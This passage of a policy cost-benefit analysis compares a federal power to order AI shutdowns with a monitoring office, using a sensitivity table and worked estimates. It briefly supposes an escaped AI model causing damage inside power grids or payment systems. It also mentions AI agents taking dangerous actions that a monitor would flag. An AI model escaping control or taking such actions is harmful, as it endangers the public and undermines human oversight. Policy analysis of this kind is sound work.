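Suppose a monitoring office would end the same emergency 20 days sooner for $50 million a year. Its benefit is 2% × 80% × 20 days × $500 million = $160 million, or $110 million after subtracting its cost. The office can't shut anything down, so the example assigns no cost to its false alarms, although each would take up some of a developer's staff time.

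The office comes out ahead by $25 million, a very thin margin for numbers this rough. The table changes one input at a time and shows the values at which the standby power stops being worthwhile and at which it matches the office.

| Input | Value in the example | Standby power breaks even at | Standby power equals the office at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a real need | 2% | 1.65% | 2.15% |
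| Damage per day | $500 million | $411 million | $539 million |
| Days the power saves | 60 | 49 | 63 |
| Yearly chance of a false alarm | 5% | 6.7% | 4.5% |
| Cost of a mistaken shutdown | $5 billion | $6.7 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Yearly upkeep | $150 million | $235 million | $125 million |

A change of less than 20 percent in any one input is enough to reverse the ranking. Paperwork costs hardly matter, since even the pessimistic estimate of $15 million a year would only cut the office's value from $110 million to $95 million.

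### Which inputs decide the ranking

**The chance of a real need** has the weakest evidence. Companies have sold frontier chatbots for about four years, and no event has clearly required a federal shutdown order. At the 95 percent confidence level, four years without such an event rule out only a yearly chance above about 53 percent. The record is consistent with both a 1 percent chance, at which the standby power loses $158 million a year, and a 5 percent chance, at which it gains $813 million. Models are also getting more capable, so the past may understate the risk.

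**Damage per day** is nearly as uncertain. Jaikaran cites an estimate that cybercrime cost the United States over $450 billion in 2024, or about $1.2 billion a day, so the example assumes that one escaped model does about 40 percent as much daily damage as all cybercrime in the country. No incident in 2026 came close to that, but a model inside a power grid or a payment system might.

The calculation also leaves out the worst outcomes. If one emergency in a hundred would otherwise become a $1 trillion disaster, and the power prevented it whenever the trigger worked, it would add $160 million a year to the power's value.

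A little evidence supports the 20 **days saved** assumed for the office. In the Medicare case, a reporting deadline would have forced disclosure 14 to 26 days sooner, although the breach was over by then. The 60 days assumed for a standby power are a guess. In June, Commerce used existing law to restrict Anthropic's models three days after their release, so a new power might have saved almost no time. It would save more in the Friday case, where export controls might not apply. If the power saved only 30 days, it would have a net cost of $155 million a year.

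**False alarms** depend heavily on how Congress writes the trigger. If the June order was a mistake, which people still dispute, the government made one mistake in four years. At that rate, 25 percent a year, the power would result in a loss of about $895 million a year. But Commerce acted without a written standard, so the episode is weak evidence of how often false alarms would occur under a law that has one.

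A second, independent check would change the result more than any cut in upkeep. Under the earlier figures, it would lower detection to 64 percent, but it would also reduce false alarms to about a quarter of a percent a year and raise the power's net value to $222 million. If the second check repeated half of the first one's false alarms, the net value would be about $112 million, almost the same as the office's.

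Congress controls **the cost of a mistaken shutdown** more directly than any other input. At the same daily cost, an 18-day shutdown like June's would cost $3 billion, and the power to order shutdowns would have a net benefit of $183 million a year. Orders that slow a model down or move customers to an earlier version would cost even less.

The example compares each option with doing nothing, but Congress could adopt both. If the office already saves 20 days and the power brings the total to 60, the power adds 40 days. Those days are worth $320 million a year, but the power costs $395 million, for a net loss of $75 million. With a fully independent second check, it would have a net gain of about $94 million. Sharing staff with the office would improve both figures.

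If-then commitments need a different calculation because they are meant to prevent emergencies. Suppose that without any of these laws, an emergency would last 90 days and cost $45 billion. If monitoring and drills cost a dozen developers $5 million each per year, or $60 million in total, they would pay for themselves by cutting the yearly chance of an emergency from 2 percent to about 1.87 percent. There are no data on how much such rules would reduce the chance, but OpenAI's finding that its ordinary monitor would have flagged many of its agents' dangerous actions suggests that a reduction of that size is plausible.
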